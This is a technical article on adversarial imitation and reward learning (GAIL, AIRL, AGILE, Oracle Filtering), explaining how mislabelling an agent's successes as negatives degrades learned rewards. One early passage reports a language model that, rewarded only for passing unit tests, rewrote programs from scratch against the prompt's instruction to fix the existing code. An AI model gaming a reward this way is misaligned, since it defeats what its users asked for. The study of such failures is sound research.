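# Positive-unlabelled learning and mislabelled successes in adversarial reward learning

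## Learning a reward by comparing demonstrations with the agent's own attempts

Adversarial reward learning methods train an artificial agent on a task for which nobody has written a formula for success. A person or a stronger system first supplies demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. A classifier then learns to tell the demonstrations from the agent's own attempts, and its output serves as the agent's reward. Training moves the agent towards behaviour that the classifier cannot tell from the demonstrations.

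These methods all label the agent's attempts as failures in the classifier's training data, even when the attempts succeed, so the reward can get worse once the agent begins to do the task properly. Researchers have tried several remedies, including positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and an unsorted mixture of positives and negatives.

### Why learn a reward at all

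Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that takes in the current state and gives a probability to each available action. The policy is usually a neural network. Running it produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less.

A reward for chess is easy to write, such as +1 for a win. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues write in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) that for many real-world tasks, designing a correct reward is tedious or impossible, while demonstrating the right behaviour is often easy and cheap.

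It is hard to write a reward function by hand for an agent that follows language instructions. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, give the example of an agent told to build an L-like shape from red blocks. Correct results can differ in the position and orientation of the shape and in the positions of the irrelevant blue blocks. A hand-written reward function would have to check every instruction in the language against every possible scene. In one of their tasks, on a five-by-five grid, 36 instructions had about 390 million correct final scenes in total. For that task, they used 100,000 examples of correct scenes instead of writing a reward function.

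Even a hand-written reward may leave out part of what people want. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a language model bugs to fix and rewarded it only for passing unit tests. The model ended up rewriting programs from scratch, although the prompt told it to correct the existing code.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Its errors compound because a small mistake takes the policy into a state that no demonstration covers, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is close to optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Many of its algorithms require a lot of computation because they repeat a full run of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward.

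### One round of GAIL

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, a procedure that needs less computation and alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. In GAIL, the policy replaces the image generator, and the second network, the discriminator, compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's.

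The discriminator gives each sample x a score D(x) between 0 and 1, which from here on is high for demonstrations. In GAIL, a sample is a state-action pair. Later methods also use single states, whole trajectories or written answers.

1. The agent acts. The current policy runs in the environment, and what it produces is a fresh set of agent samples.
2. Every demonstration receives the label "positive" and every agent sample the label "negative". Nobody checks whether an agent sample accomplishes the task. The label records only where the sample came from.
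3. The discriminator takes a gradient step that lowers the cross-entropy loss on these labels.
4. The updated discriminator scores the agent samples, a formula turns the scores into rewards, and the policy takes a step that makes well-rewarded actions more probable.

The loss in the third step is

L(D) = −E_demo[log D(x)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(x))]

where E_demo and E_agent are averages over demonstrations and agent samples. The first term is small when D is near 1 on demonstrations, the second when D is near 0 on agent samples. Confident errors cost a great deal. A demonstration with D = 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the first average before division by the number of samples, and one with D = 0.01 adds about 4.6.

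For the fourth step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Their objective also has a term that favours policies with more varied actions, though they switched it off in all but one of their tasks. The policy receives only the reward from the discriminator, whereas an image generator gets a gradient directly through its classifier.

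It helps to know what D converges to if the policy stands still. Suppose that a sample x turns up with frequency p among demonstrations and q among agent samples, and that both sources have equal weight. Its contribution to the loss is −p log D − q log(1 − D), and setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p / (p + q)

So an ideal discriminator measures how much more common a sample is among demonstrations than among the agent's attempts. A sample equally common in both gets a score of one half. The formula does not account for whether the sample is a success. Ho and Ermon showed that a policy trained against this discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own behaviour and the expert's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

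The procedure worked well in simulation. On a humanoid walking task, behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data that Ho and Ermon tried. However, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that although GAIL could learn a usable reward from as few as 200 expert steps, the agent might need 25 million steps of its own. They cut that number by about a factor of ten, in part by keeping the agent's past samples in a replay buffer and training on batches drawn from it. The buffer holds samples from earlier policies, so the discriminator's negatives come from older and less skilled versions of the agent as well as from the current one.

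### Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

Several formulas are in use. The table gives the reward that each one pays at three values of D, with natural logarithms.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| [D above 0.5] | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

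The first is GAIL's reward. The third comes from a successor to GAIL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), and equals the logarithm of p/q when the discriminator is ideal. The fourth, which is 1 when D exceeds one half and 0 otherwise, comes from Bahdanau and colleagues' method, AGILE. Damani and colleagues use D itself. They multiply it by 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and by 0 if it fails, so if the reward were negative, a correct answer would score lower than a wrong one.

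Under all of these formulas, the reward never falls as D rises, but the choice among them matters because rewards add up over an episode. With −log(1 − D), the reward is never negative, so an agent can gain by making the episode longer, whereas log D is never positive, so an agent can gain by ending the episode early.

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. The demonstration goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A detour goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. The discriminator's output D is one half for the step from first to second, two thirds for the step to the goal and close to zero for the step back. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44. The agent therefore gets more reward for taking the longer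 route, even though the discriminator correctly recognises that the step back is not in the demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues found the same bias in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In half of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer episodes went with better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst. The advantage of −log(1 − D) disappeared once the discriminator also scored the state after an episode's end, which had previously counted as zero. A good result with −log(1 − D) can therefore come more from the bias than from the demonstrations.

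The formulas also differ in where they are steep. Between D = 0.01 and D = 0.1, log D rises by 2.3 and −log(1 − D) by less than 0.1, so log D separates bad attempts from slightly better ones far more sharply. Near D = 1, −log(1 − D) is steeper. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that researchers have worked much more on stabilising the discriminator than on converting its output into a reward, and that this conversion also affects stability.

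### Papers differ on which way D points

In Ho and Ermon's paper, the discriminator's output D is high for the agent. The discriminator maximises E_agent[log D] + E_demo[log(1 − D)], and the policy minimises log D. Most later work makes D high for demonstrations instead, a difference that Orsini and colleagues warn of in a footnote. Converting Ho and Ermon's cost to the later convention replaces D with 1 − D, which gives a reward of −log(1 − D).

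The two conventions have caused confusion. In an appendix, Bahdanau and colleagues correct an earlier version of their paper, which took GAIL's reward to be log D. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) lists log D as the GAIL reward, while Orsini and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues list −log(1 − D). Kostrikov and colleagues write the training objective using Ho and Ermon's convention but discuss reward formulas that assume the opposite one.

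If someone copies log D across as the reward when D is high for demonstrations, the system still learns in roughly the right direction, so the mistake is hard to notice. However, the bias over episode length changes. Pairing −log(1 − D) with a discriminator trained in Ho and Ermon's direction, where D is high for the agent's own attempts, is much worse because it rewards the agent for being unlike the demonstrations.

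### A red block beside a blue one

Suppose an agent is instructed to put a red block beside a blue one. The demonstrations are 100 pictures of finished scenes, each with the two blocks side by side. The agent's samples are 100 pictures of its own finished scenes. Early in training, perhaps two of these show the blocks side by side, by luck. Later, 60 do. The success share α, which is the true fraction of agent samples that are successes, therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.60.

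In both cases, all 100 agent pictures are labelled negative. At the later stage, 60 of them satisfy the instruction. Some of those 60 may have the blocks in the same cells as a demonstration, and the loss then pushes D up on the demonstration and down on the matching agent picture. D can then distinguish the two only by features irrelevant to the task, such as lighting, which degrades the reward.

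The value of α depends on what counts as a sample. If the discriminator classifies whole episodes, α is the agent's success rate. Bahdanau and colleagues instead store individual states from episodes of 30 steps, so an agent that reached the goal at the last step of every episode would have a success rate of 100% but an α of 1/30. The system cannot calculate α from its own data in either case, because a reliable way to count successes would already be a reward function.

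Whether the 60 labels are wrong depends on what the discriminator is meant to distinguish. GAIL trains it to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and for that purpose every label is correct. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that in most applications people care more about getting the task done than about copying the expert faithfully. The discriminator should then separate success from failure, and for that purpose the 60 labels are errors. The argument is weaker when matching the expert's manner is part of the goal, as it is for Damani and colleagues, who want bug fixes that look like a human programmer's.

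### Two meanings of "false negative"

The literature uses "false negative" for two different errors. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020), it means a successful agent episode used as a negative training example. This is an error in the training labels, and "mislabelled success" is a clearer name for it. In ordinary statistical usage, a false negative is an error in a classifier's output. A trained reward model makes this error, a "missed reward", when it gives little or no reward to a success.

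Bahdanau and colleagues use "false negative" in both senses. In describing their method, they apply it to successes among the negatives. In their results, they compare the model's output with the true reward and report false negatives, meaning missed rewards, at under 3% of rewards. This figure does not measure how many successes the discriminator trained on as negatives.

Wrong labels do not always lead to wrong rewards. In the block example at α = 0.60, the successes are 100 demonstrations and 60 agent pictures. An ideal discriminator that used only whether the blocks were side by side would give each of them D = 100/160, or about 0.63. With a reward threshold of one half, the agent would still receive a reward for every success, despite the 60 wrong labels. A poorly trained discriminator can also fail to reward successes when all its labels are correct.

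### Who noticed, and when

Bahdanau and colleagues described mislabelled successes in June 2018. Żołna, Reed and colleagues did the same in October 2019 in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, followed by Xu and Denil in November 2019 and Żołna with a different group of co-authors in February 2020.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in October 2025, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar rejected automatically labelling a language model's own attempts as negative. In November 2025, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov reported a related difficulty in *Escaping the Verifier*, and Chi, Wu and colleagues also trained a language model against a discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Damani and colleagues also trained one this way in July 2026.

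## Why the reward degrades as the agent improves

Even when successes are mislabelled, an ideal discriminator scores them above failures as long as the agent still fails sometimes. But the wrong labels shrink the gap between the two scores. When the gap is small, problems that did little harm early in training, such as a difference in lighting or too few demonstrations, can determine which attempts earn a reward.

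### How far the scores fall

The ideal discriminator outputs D*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is the frequency of sample x among demonstrations and q(x) is its frequency among agent samples. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proved this for generated images, and the same proof works for states, trajectories or answers. The proof assumes that the discriminator can set D separately for every x.

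To bring success into the formula, split the agent's samples into successes and failures:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) f(x)

Here α is the success share, s is the distribution of the agent's successes and f is the distribution of its failures. In the simplest case, the agent's successes look just like the demonstrations, so s = p, and no failure looks like a demonstration. Then q = αp on a success, and

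D* = p / (p + αp) = 1 / (1 + α)

On a failure p is zero, so D* is zero too.

| Success share α | D* on a success | Reward −log(1 − D*) | Loss left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unbounded | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

These numbers and those in the block examples below are calculated for illustration, not measured. A failure earns zero reward in every row except the last, so successes earn more. In the last row the agent never fails, so the training data contains no failures and the loss doesn't constrain the score a failure would get.

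The effect of the shrinking gap depends on the reward formula. At α = 0.8, the discriminator's output for a success exceeds AGILE's threshold of one half by less than 0.06, so an error of that size removes the entire reward. With −log(1 − D), the same error lowers the reward from 0.81 to 0.69.

The balance of the training batches also matters. Bahdanau and colleagues used equal numbers of positives and negatives in each batch. If a batch held two agent samples for every demonstration, D* on a success would be 1/(1 + 2α), and successes would drop to the threshold at α = 0.5.

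The last column of the table gives the loss that remains when the discriminator uses only whether the attempt succeeded. It equals log(1 + α) + α log((1 + α)/α). At α = 1 it reaches log 4, which Goodfellow and colleagues showed is the loss when the two distributions are identical. Learning anything else can reduce the loss by at most this remaining amount, which is about 0.10 at α = 0.02 and 1.24 at α = 0.8. The discriminator therefore has more to gain from finding an irrelevant difference between the two sources as the agent improves.

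### Lighting, camera noise and memorised pictures

Żołna and colleagues described this problem in their 2019 paper on simulated robot arms. An unskilled agent differs from the expert both in task-relevant features and in spurious ones, which have nothing to do with the task, so the discriminator can rely on either kind. As the agent improves, the task-relevant features become less useful for telling it from the expert, so the discriminator relies more on the spurious ones and the rewards become uninformative.

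The block example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of the demonstration pictures are brightly lit but only 10% of the agent's pictures are, whether or not the blocks are in the right place. At α = 0.02, an ideal discriminator gives a dimly lit success 0.1/(0.1 + 0.018), or 0.85. At α = 0.8, it gives the same picture 0.1/(0.1 + 0.72), or 0.12. The dimly lit pictures, which make up 90% of the agent's successes, now fall below a threshold of one half, while a brightly lit success still scores 0.92. The lighting has not changed during training, but it now accounts for most of the difference in reward between successes.

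If the agent can control the feature, the policy learns to copy it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and its successors penalise any feature whose frequency differs between the two sources, relevant or not. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) points out that the policy may therefore converge on states that do not amount to meaningful behaviour. If the agent cannot control the feature, the reward varies in ways that its actions cannot influence. Żołna and colleagues expected the problem to be worse for robots than for image generators, because an image generator controls every pixel its discriminator receives, while a robot does not control the room's brightness or the objects' starting positions. In their simulations, a GAIL agent that could lift a block failed when other objects were in the scene.

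They also doubted that generic regularisation, which limits how complex a function the discriminator can learn, would solve this. A spurious feature is often easier to learn than a relevant one, so a strong limit may leave the discriminator with only the spurious feature.

With few enough demonstrations, the discriminator can memorise them and does not need a shared feature like lighting. The formula for D* uses the true frequencies p and q, which are unknown, so *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes the ideal discriminator from an empirical one trained on a finite dataset. Given 100 demonstration pictures, each with its own pattern of camera noise, a large network can learn to output 1 for those pictures and 0 for everything else. Its training loss is then close to zero, but every agent sample scores near zero too, so successes get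 no more reward than failures.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would cause overfitting. Their method instead alternates between a few discriminator steps and one generator step, though their experiments used one of each. Bahdanau and colleagues found it crucial to cap the size of the weights in AGILE's discriminator after every update.

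In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tested directly for memorisation. They ran the discriminator on samples from the expert policy that it had not seen in training, and counted how often it attributed them to the agent. They treated a rate above 50% as a sign of overfitting. Their demonstrations came from eight expert trajectories. The original version of AIRL trains its discriminator on the agent's latest batch of experience and an equal number of demonstration samples. In their set-up that batch was 1,024 steps, which they judged too small, so they pooled several batches.

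On Catcher, a simple game where a paddle catches falling blocks, the larger training set gave the biggest improvement of any change tested. On the racing game Enduro, the agent scored zero with the small set and some points with the large one, though far fewer than the expert's 400 or more. The Enduro agents never drove well, so mislabelled successes cannot explain the failure there, and memorisation can ruin a reward even when every negative label is correct.

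The discriminator becomes more likely to memorise the demonstrations as the agent improves. Żołna and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that performs perfectly. Its behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's, so the discriminator can lower its loss only by fitting accidental details of the demonstrations. The reward for a success can then fall as low as the reward for a failure.

### Successes that are rare among the demonstrations

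More data would not fix every case, because the agent may succeed in a way that demonstrators seldom chose. Tucker and colleagues note that demonstrations often contain several equally good solutions. For instance, a player can dodge an obstacle by going left or right, and the choice may depend on small details or chance.

Suppose that the instruction is again to put a red block beside a blue one. In 90% of the demonstrations the red block ends up on the left, and in 10% it ends up on the right. The agent has learned to put it on the right. Of its 100 pictures, 80 show the red block on the right, 10 show it on the left and 10 are failures. An ideal discriminator with unlimited data gives these scores:

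| Outcome | Share of demonstrations | Share of agent samples | D* | −log(1 − D*) | [D* above 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1 |
| Red on the right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two outcomes both satisfy the instruction. Red on the right earns slightly more reward than a failure under −log(1 − D). The threshold gives it the same reward as a failure, so 80 of the agent's 90 successes go unrewarded.

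D* exceeds one half only when p is greater than q, so an outcome loses its reward once the agent produces it at least as often as the demonstrators do. An agent that often fails can stay below that limit for every kind of success, because successes make up only a fraction α of its samples. This margin disappears as α approaches 1. An agent that always succeeds, but in different proportions from the demonstrators, must produce at least one kind of success more often than they do, and that kind loses its reward.

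### When scores approach one half

Even if none of this goes wrong, the reward degrades as the agent's samples come to resemble the demonstrations in every respect. All the scores approach one half and the true differences in reward between attempts approach zero, but the discriminator's errors do not shrink with them. If error alone moves its output between 0.45 and 0.55, the reward log D − log(1 − D) varies between about −0.2 and 0.2. This variation hardly matters when the true differences are several units, but when the scores are near one half it makes up most of the reward the policy receives.

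*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested the effect of such errors in a related setting, where a discriminator learns alongside the policy but predicts a label from a trajectory instead of telling demonstrations from attempts. Under the same reward formula, the policy learned better with a discriminator taken from a finished training run than with one that was still learning. The gap measures the harm done by an unfinished discriminator, but it does not isolate what happens near one half.

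Rescaling the reward, a common way to stabilise training, may make the noise worse. Tucker and colleagues rescaled their rewards to keep the mean and spread constant over time, because the discriminator keeps changing and reinforcement learning algorithms work best with a steady scale. If the only variation left is error with a standard deviation of 0.05, rescaling to a standard deviation of 1 multiplies that error by 20. This follows from the arithmetic, and they did not test for it.

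The bias over episode length also remains. At D = 0.5, the reward for every step is 0.69 under −log(1 − D) and −0.69 under log D. A policy that has matched the expert can therefore drift towards longer episodes under the first reward and shorter ones under the second, in addition to drifting at random.

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, identified another source of drift in GAIL's objective. They modelled the training of the policy and the discriminator as a pair of differential equations. They found that the intended end point, where the policy equals the expert's and D = 0.5, is an equilibrium only if the objective has no bonus for varied actions. At that point the discriminator's reward is the same for every action, but the bonus still favours some actions over others, so it pushes the policy away from the expert's.

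Ho and Ermon mostly trained without this bonus, so the result does not explain any instability in those experiments. The theorem also does not show whether training could settle at a nearby policy slightly more random than the expert's.

### The loop

Bahdanau and colleagues described the consequence in 2018. As the policy improves, more of the stored negatives are really goal states, the discriminator's accuracy drops, and the policy gets worse. Taken a little further, the process looks like this:

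1. The policy improves and α rises.
2. The gap between the scores of successes and failures narrows, and the loss left over for irrelevant features grows. The discriminator starts to fit lighting, noise or the demonstrators' habits.
3. Good attempts earn less reward, or an arbitrary amount. The policy follows the reward and succeeds less often.
4. With more failures among the negatives, success again separates demonstrations from agent samples. The reward improves, and the policy can recover.

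A replay buffer delays these steps. While the agent is improving, old failures in the buffer keep the effective α below the current success rate, which temporarily protects the reward. After the agent gets worse, the buffer still holds recent successes, which slows the recovery. The fourth step may also never happen, because a discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations gives every agent sample a low score whatever α is, so a return to failure does not repair the reward.

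Research on image generators gives the clearest account of when such a loop keeps going and when it dies down. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied the smallest possible example. The generator outputs a single number θ, and all the real data sit at 0. The discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ, and the generator moves against the slope. With infinitely small steps, training follows

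dθ/dt = −ψ f′(ψθ)  and  dψ/dt = θ f′(ψθ)

where f comes from the loss function and f′, its derivative, is positive for the usual loss. Multiplying the first equation by 2θ and the second by 2ψ and adding them gives zero, so θ² + ψ² never changes. The pair moves round a circle for ever. When the generator reaches the right answer, θ = 0, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes the generator out the other side.

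Updating both networks at the same time with steps of realistic size makes them spiral outwards at any learning rate. In experiments, updating them in turn produced steady cycles.

A penalty on the discriminator's slope subtracts a term γψ from the second equation, where γ sets the strength of the penalty, and θ² + ψ² then shrinks at the rate 2γψ². Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with this type of penalty, or with noise added to the discriminator's inputs, converges if it starts close enough to the solution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) proves that training with a newer objective also circles without the penalty and converges locally with it.

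Earlier work showed that training with an unpenalised discriminator settles instead of cycling when the real and generated data are both spread smoothly over the whole space of possible inputs. Photographs, including those from a robot's camera, probably do not meet that condition, since they occupy a thin slice of all possible pixel patterns.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence under another condition, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each sufficiently small change to the generator. With a finite set of demonstrations, this condition conflicts with the need to avoid memorisation, because training the discriminator for longer fits it more closely to the data it has, which may move it further from the ideal discriminator.

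How the reward degrades also depends on its formula. In the blocks example, suppose the agent always succeeds and always puts red on the left, as 90% of the demonstrations do. D* for this outcome is then 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, which is below AGILE's threshold, so the agent earns nothing. If it tries putting red on the right, it earns a reward of 1. Once it has switched entirely, red on the right scores only 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, and only red on the left earns a reward. Matching the 90:10 split exactly also earns nothing, because every score is one half and none exceeds the threshold. With −log(1 − D), the exact split earns 0.69 for both outcomes, and any departure from it lowers the reward for the outcome that has become too common. This pushes the agent back towards the split, whereas the threshold keeps it switching. AGILE discards some of the agent's highest-scoring samples before training the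 discriminator, which moves it away from this extreme case.

These results only partly carry over to reinforcement learning, because a policy does not receive the discriminator's slope and its actions change the distribution of its future states. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of earlier theory on GAIL, one proof shows convergence to a stationary point, which need not be the expert's policy. Other proofs show convergence to the expert's policy but require strong assumptions, such as independent samples and linear dynamics.

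Luo and colleagues observed oscillation in their experiments. They trained simulated robots on five movement tasks using four demonstrations and Kostrikov and colleagues' version of GAIL. On the Reacher task, the agent's return kept spiking after it had matched the expert's. On Walker 2D, it swung up and down throughout training. Luo and colleagues then added a penalty proportional to (D − ½)² to the discriminator's objective, which pulls its score, D, towards one half. The swings shrank by a factor of more than three on Walker 2D and about ten on the Ant task. In a separate comparison with the original GAIL, the penalty raised the average return on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411, against 2,408 for the expert, and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21.

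Pushing scores towards one half helps, even though scores near one half are part of the problem. The penalty reduces the true differences in reward, but it also prevents the extreme scores that a discriminator gives when it has memorised data or moved too far ahead of the policy. In these tasks, steady rewards evidently mattered more than large differences between them. The tasks measure movement on a continuous scale and have no clear line between success and failure, so the swings cannot be attributed specifically to mislabelled successes. The convergence proof for the method also covers only a simplified one-step version, which changes the policy's objective as well as the discriminator's.

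### Is a score of one half the intended result?

A serious objection to calling any of this degradation is that a flat reward can be a sign that training has finished. Ho and Ermon designed GAIL to match the expert's distribution of states and actions. When the match is exact, p equals q and D is one half everywhere, so the reward is flat. Xu and Denil criticise GAIL's labels, but they acknowledge in a footnote that its reward is meant only for imitation, not for recovering the task's true reward.

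If the goal is imitation, the objection is largely right. An agent that puts the red block on the right 80% of the time is a poor imitator of people who do so 10% of the time, and a low reward correctly pushes it to change. Someone who wants only the finished policy can save it and discard the discriminator.

However, the flat end point exists only if the agent can match the demonstrations. If their lighting differs from the agent's and the agent cannot change it, the ideal discriminator never reaches one half. The match also has to last as training continues, which the drift and cycles described above can prevent. Scores near one half do not prove that the agent matches the expert, because the theorem concerns an ideal discriminator, and a weak or barely trained one also outputs about one half for everything.

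The objection fails when the goal is to complete the task. An agent that always puts the blocks side by side has nothing left to learn about the instruction, yet distribution matching still pushes it to reproduce a 90:10 split that the instruction doesn't require. In the process, a thresholded reward may count most of its successes as failures. Xu and Denil's case against GAIL's labels depends on giving task completion priority over matching the distribution.

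It also fails when people want to keep the reward model and use it again. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject GAIL's discriminator for this purpose because a perfectly trained one outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own action probability π into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

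Only f is learned. When D reaches one half, exp(f) must equal π, so f equals log π. The discriminator's output is then constant, but f is still higher for the actions the expert prefers. Fu and colleagues split f into a correction term and a reward that can depend on the state alone, so that the reward remains valid when the environment's dynamics change. In their transfer tests, this reward could train new agents where GAIL's could not.

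AIRL still uses every agent sample as a negative, and its structure does not guarantee stable training. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, it averaged −121 on Ant, compared with −349 for a random policy and 2,087 for GAIL.

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) instead labels trajectories as successes or failures, using a success signal from the simulator, and trains the discriminator to separate the two. It keeps old trajectories in buffers so that both kinds are always available. The difference between success and failure does not shrink as the agent improves, so the discriminator stays informative throughout training. In tests on three families of robot tasks, with more than 1,000 variants in total, new agents trained with the learned rewards on unseen objects did better than agents trained with the success signal alone. On some tasks, they did about as well as agents trained with rewards written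 by engineers. The method requires an automatic check for success, which many problems that call for adversarial reward learning lack.

Bahdanau and colleagues reused a reward model that had no such check. After training with AGILE's filter, they made all red squares in the grid world immovable, and the agent's success rate on instructions involving red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Further training against the frozen reward model raised it to 69.3%, so the reward model evidently still encoded some of what the instructions meant.

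Distribution matching also does not require negatives that improve along with the agent. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) applies a discriminator to generative models and takes its negatives from a fixed base model, from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. If the penalty has weight one, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r), where π₀ is the base model's distribution and r is the reward. Setting r = log(p/π₀) makes that policy equal to p, the distribution of the target data. An ideal discriminator with output D gives this reward as log D − log(1 − D).

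The base model's own successes still count as negatives, but they make up a fixed share of its samples. If 20% of its samples are successes that look like the target data, a success receives a reward of log 5, or about 1.61, throughout training. To limit overfitting, the method also restricts the discriminator to features from a pretrained network.

Mu and colleagues note that with a fixed reward model, an agent can reach states that the model's training data never covered and be wrongly rewarded there. GAIL helps prevent this by constantly retraining its discriminator on the agent's latest samples. This teaches the discriminator to reject those states, but the same samples include the agent's latest successes.

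## Keeping successes out of the negatives

The most direct remedy is to take the agent's successes out of the negatives before the discriminator trains on them. In 2020, Żołna and colleagues used the task's true reward to do this, so that they could measure how much harm mislabelled successes cause. They then built negatives that rarely contain a success, without using the true reward. In 2019, Żołna and a different group of co-authors had published a method that kept most successes out of the data by ending each episode soon after the agent began to do well.

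### Deleting successes with the true reward

Oracle Filtering changes GAIL only by leaving successful episodes out of the discriminator's negatives. It uses the true reward at the end of each episode to identify successes, but the policy still learns only from the discriminator's reward. With no successes among the negatives, an ideal discriminator gives a success a score of 1 however skilled the agent becomes, whereas under GAIL the score falls towards one half as the agent improves.

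Żołna and colleagues call the filter a diagnostic because it relies on the true reward, which adversarial methods don't have. In some language-model training, however, an automatic answer check can do the filtering.

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, introduced the simulated grid world that the test used. The agent receives an instruction in simple English and a view of the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. A program checks whether its actions fulfil the instruction, which supplies the true reward, and a scripted bot produces the demonstrations. Three of the tasks take place in a single room with several objects:

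- In GoToLocal, the agent must go to an object of a given colour and type, such as the yellow key.
- In PickupLoc, the instruction may also give the object's location relative to where the agent started, such as a box in front of it.
- In PutNextLocal, the agent must put one object next to another. Moving the ball to the key does not count if the instruction was to move the key to the ball.

In the last two tasks, the final view is not enough to judge success, so the discriminator is a recurrent network that processes the whole episode and the instruction. It gives a single reward of −log(1 − D) at the end of the episode, so α here is the agent's success rate.

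The full demonstration set for each task contained as many demonstrations as behavioural cloning needed to exceed 99% success: 125,000 for GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. Żołna and colleagues also trained every method on an eighth and a sixty-fourth of each set. They counted a task as solved when the success rate exceeded 99%, and averaged results over three runs with different random seeds. A run stopped after ten successful evaluations of 500 episodes each, or after 48 hours.

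The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is a method that does not use the true reward, explained below.

| Task and share of demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Oracle Filtering | Agent Fake Conditioning with Done Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| GoToLocal, full | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
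| PickupLoc, 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| PickupLoc, full | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| PutNextLocal, full | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

GAIL solved none of the tasks, and behavioural cloning beat it in seven of the nine rows. Deleting the successes improved on GAIL in every row, with the largest gains when there were few demonstrations. With 1/64 of the demonstrations, GoToLocal rose from 52.3% to 99.5%, PickupLoc from 60.4% to 98.2% and PutNextLocal from 26.9% to 66.7%. With the full sets, the gain was between 1.0 and 2.5 percentage points.

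The problem can occur even when the task is always the same. In GoToRedBall, the agent always has to go to a red ball. With about 2,000 demonstrations, GAIL reached 78.5% and Oracle Filtering reached 99.7%. With 125,000 demonstrations, GAIL reached 99.4% and Oracle Filtering reached 99.8%.

This is strong evidence that mislabelled successes do harm, because the two methods differ only in which agent episodes serve as negatives. The size of the gain on PutNextLocal is harder to explain. If 27% of the negatives are successes, an ideal discriminator still scores a success at 1/1.27, or 0.79, and a failure close to zero. Unless the agent had done much better earlier in the run, the discriminator must have been far from ideal for the wrong labels to do this much damage. It probably memorised the demonstrations, since about 3,900 are easier to memorise than 250,000.

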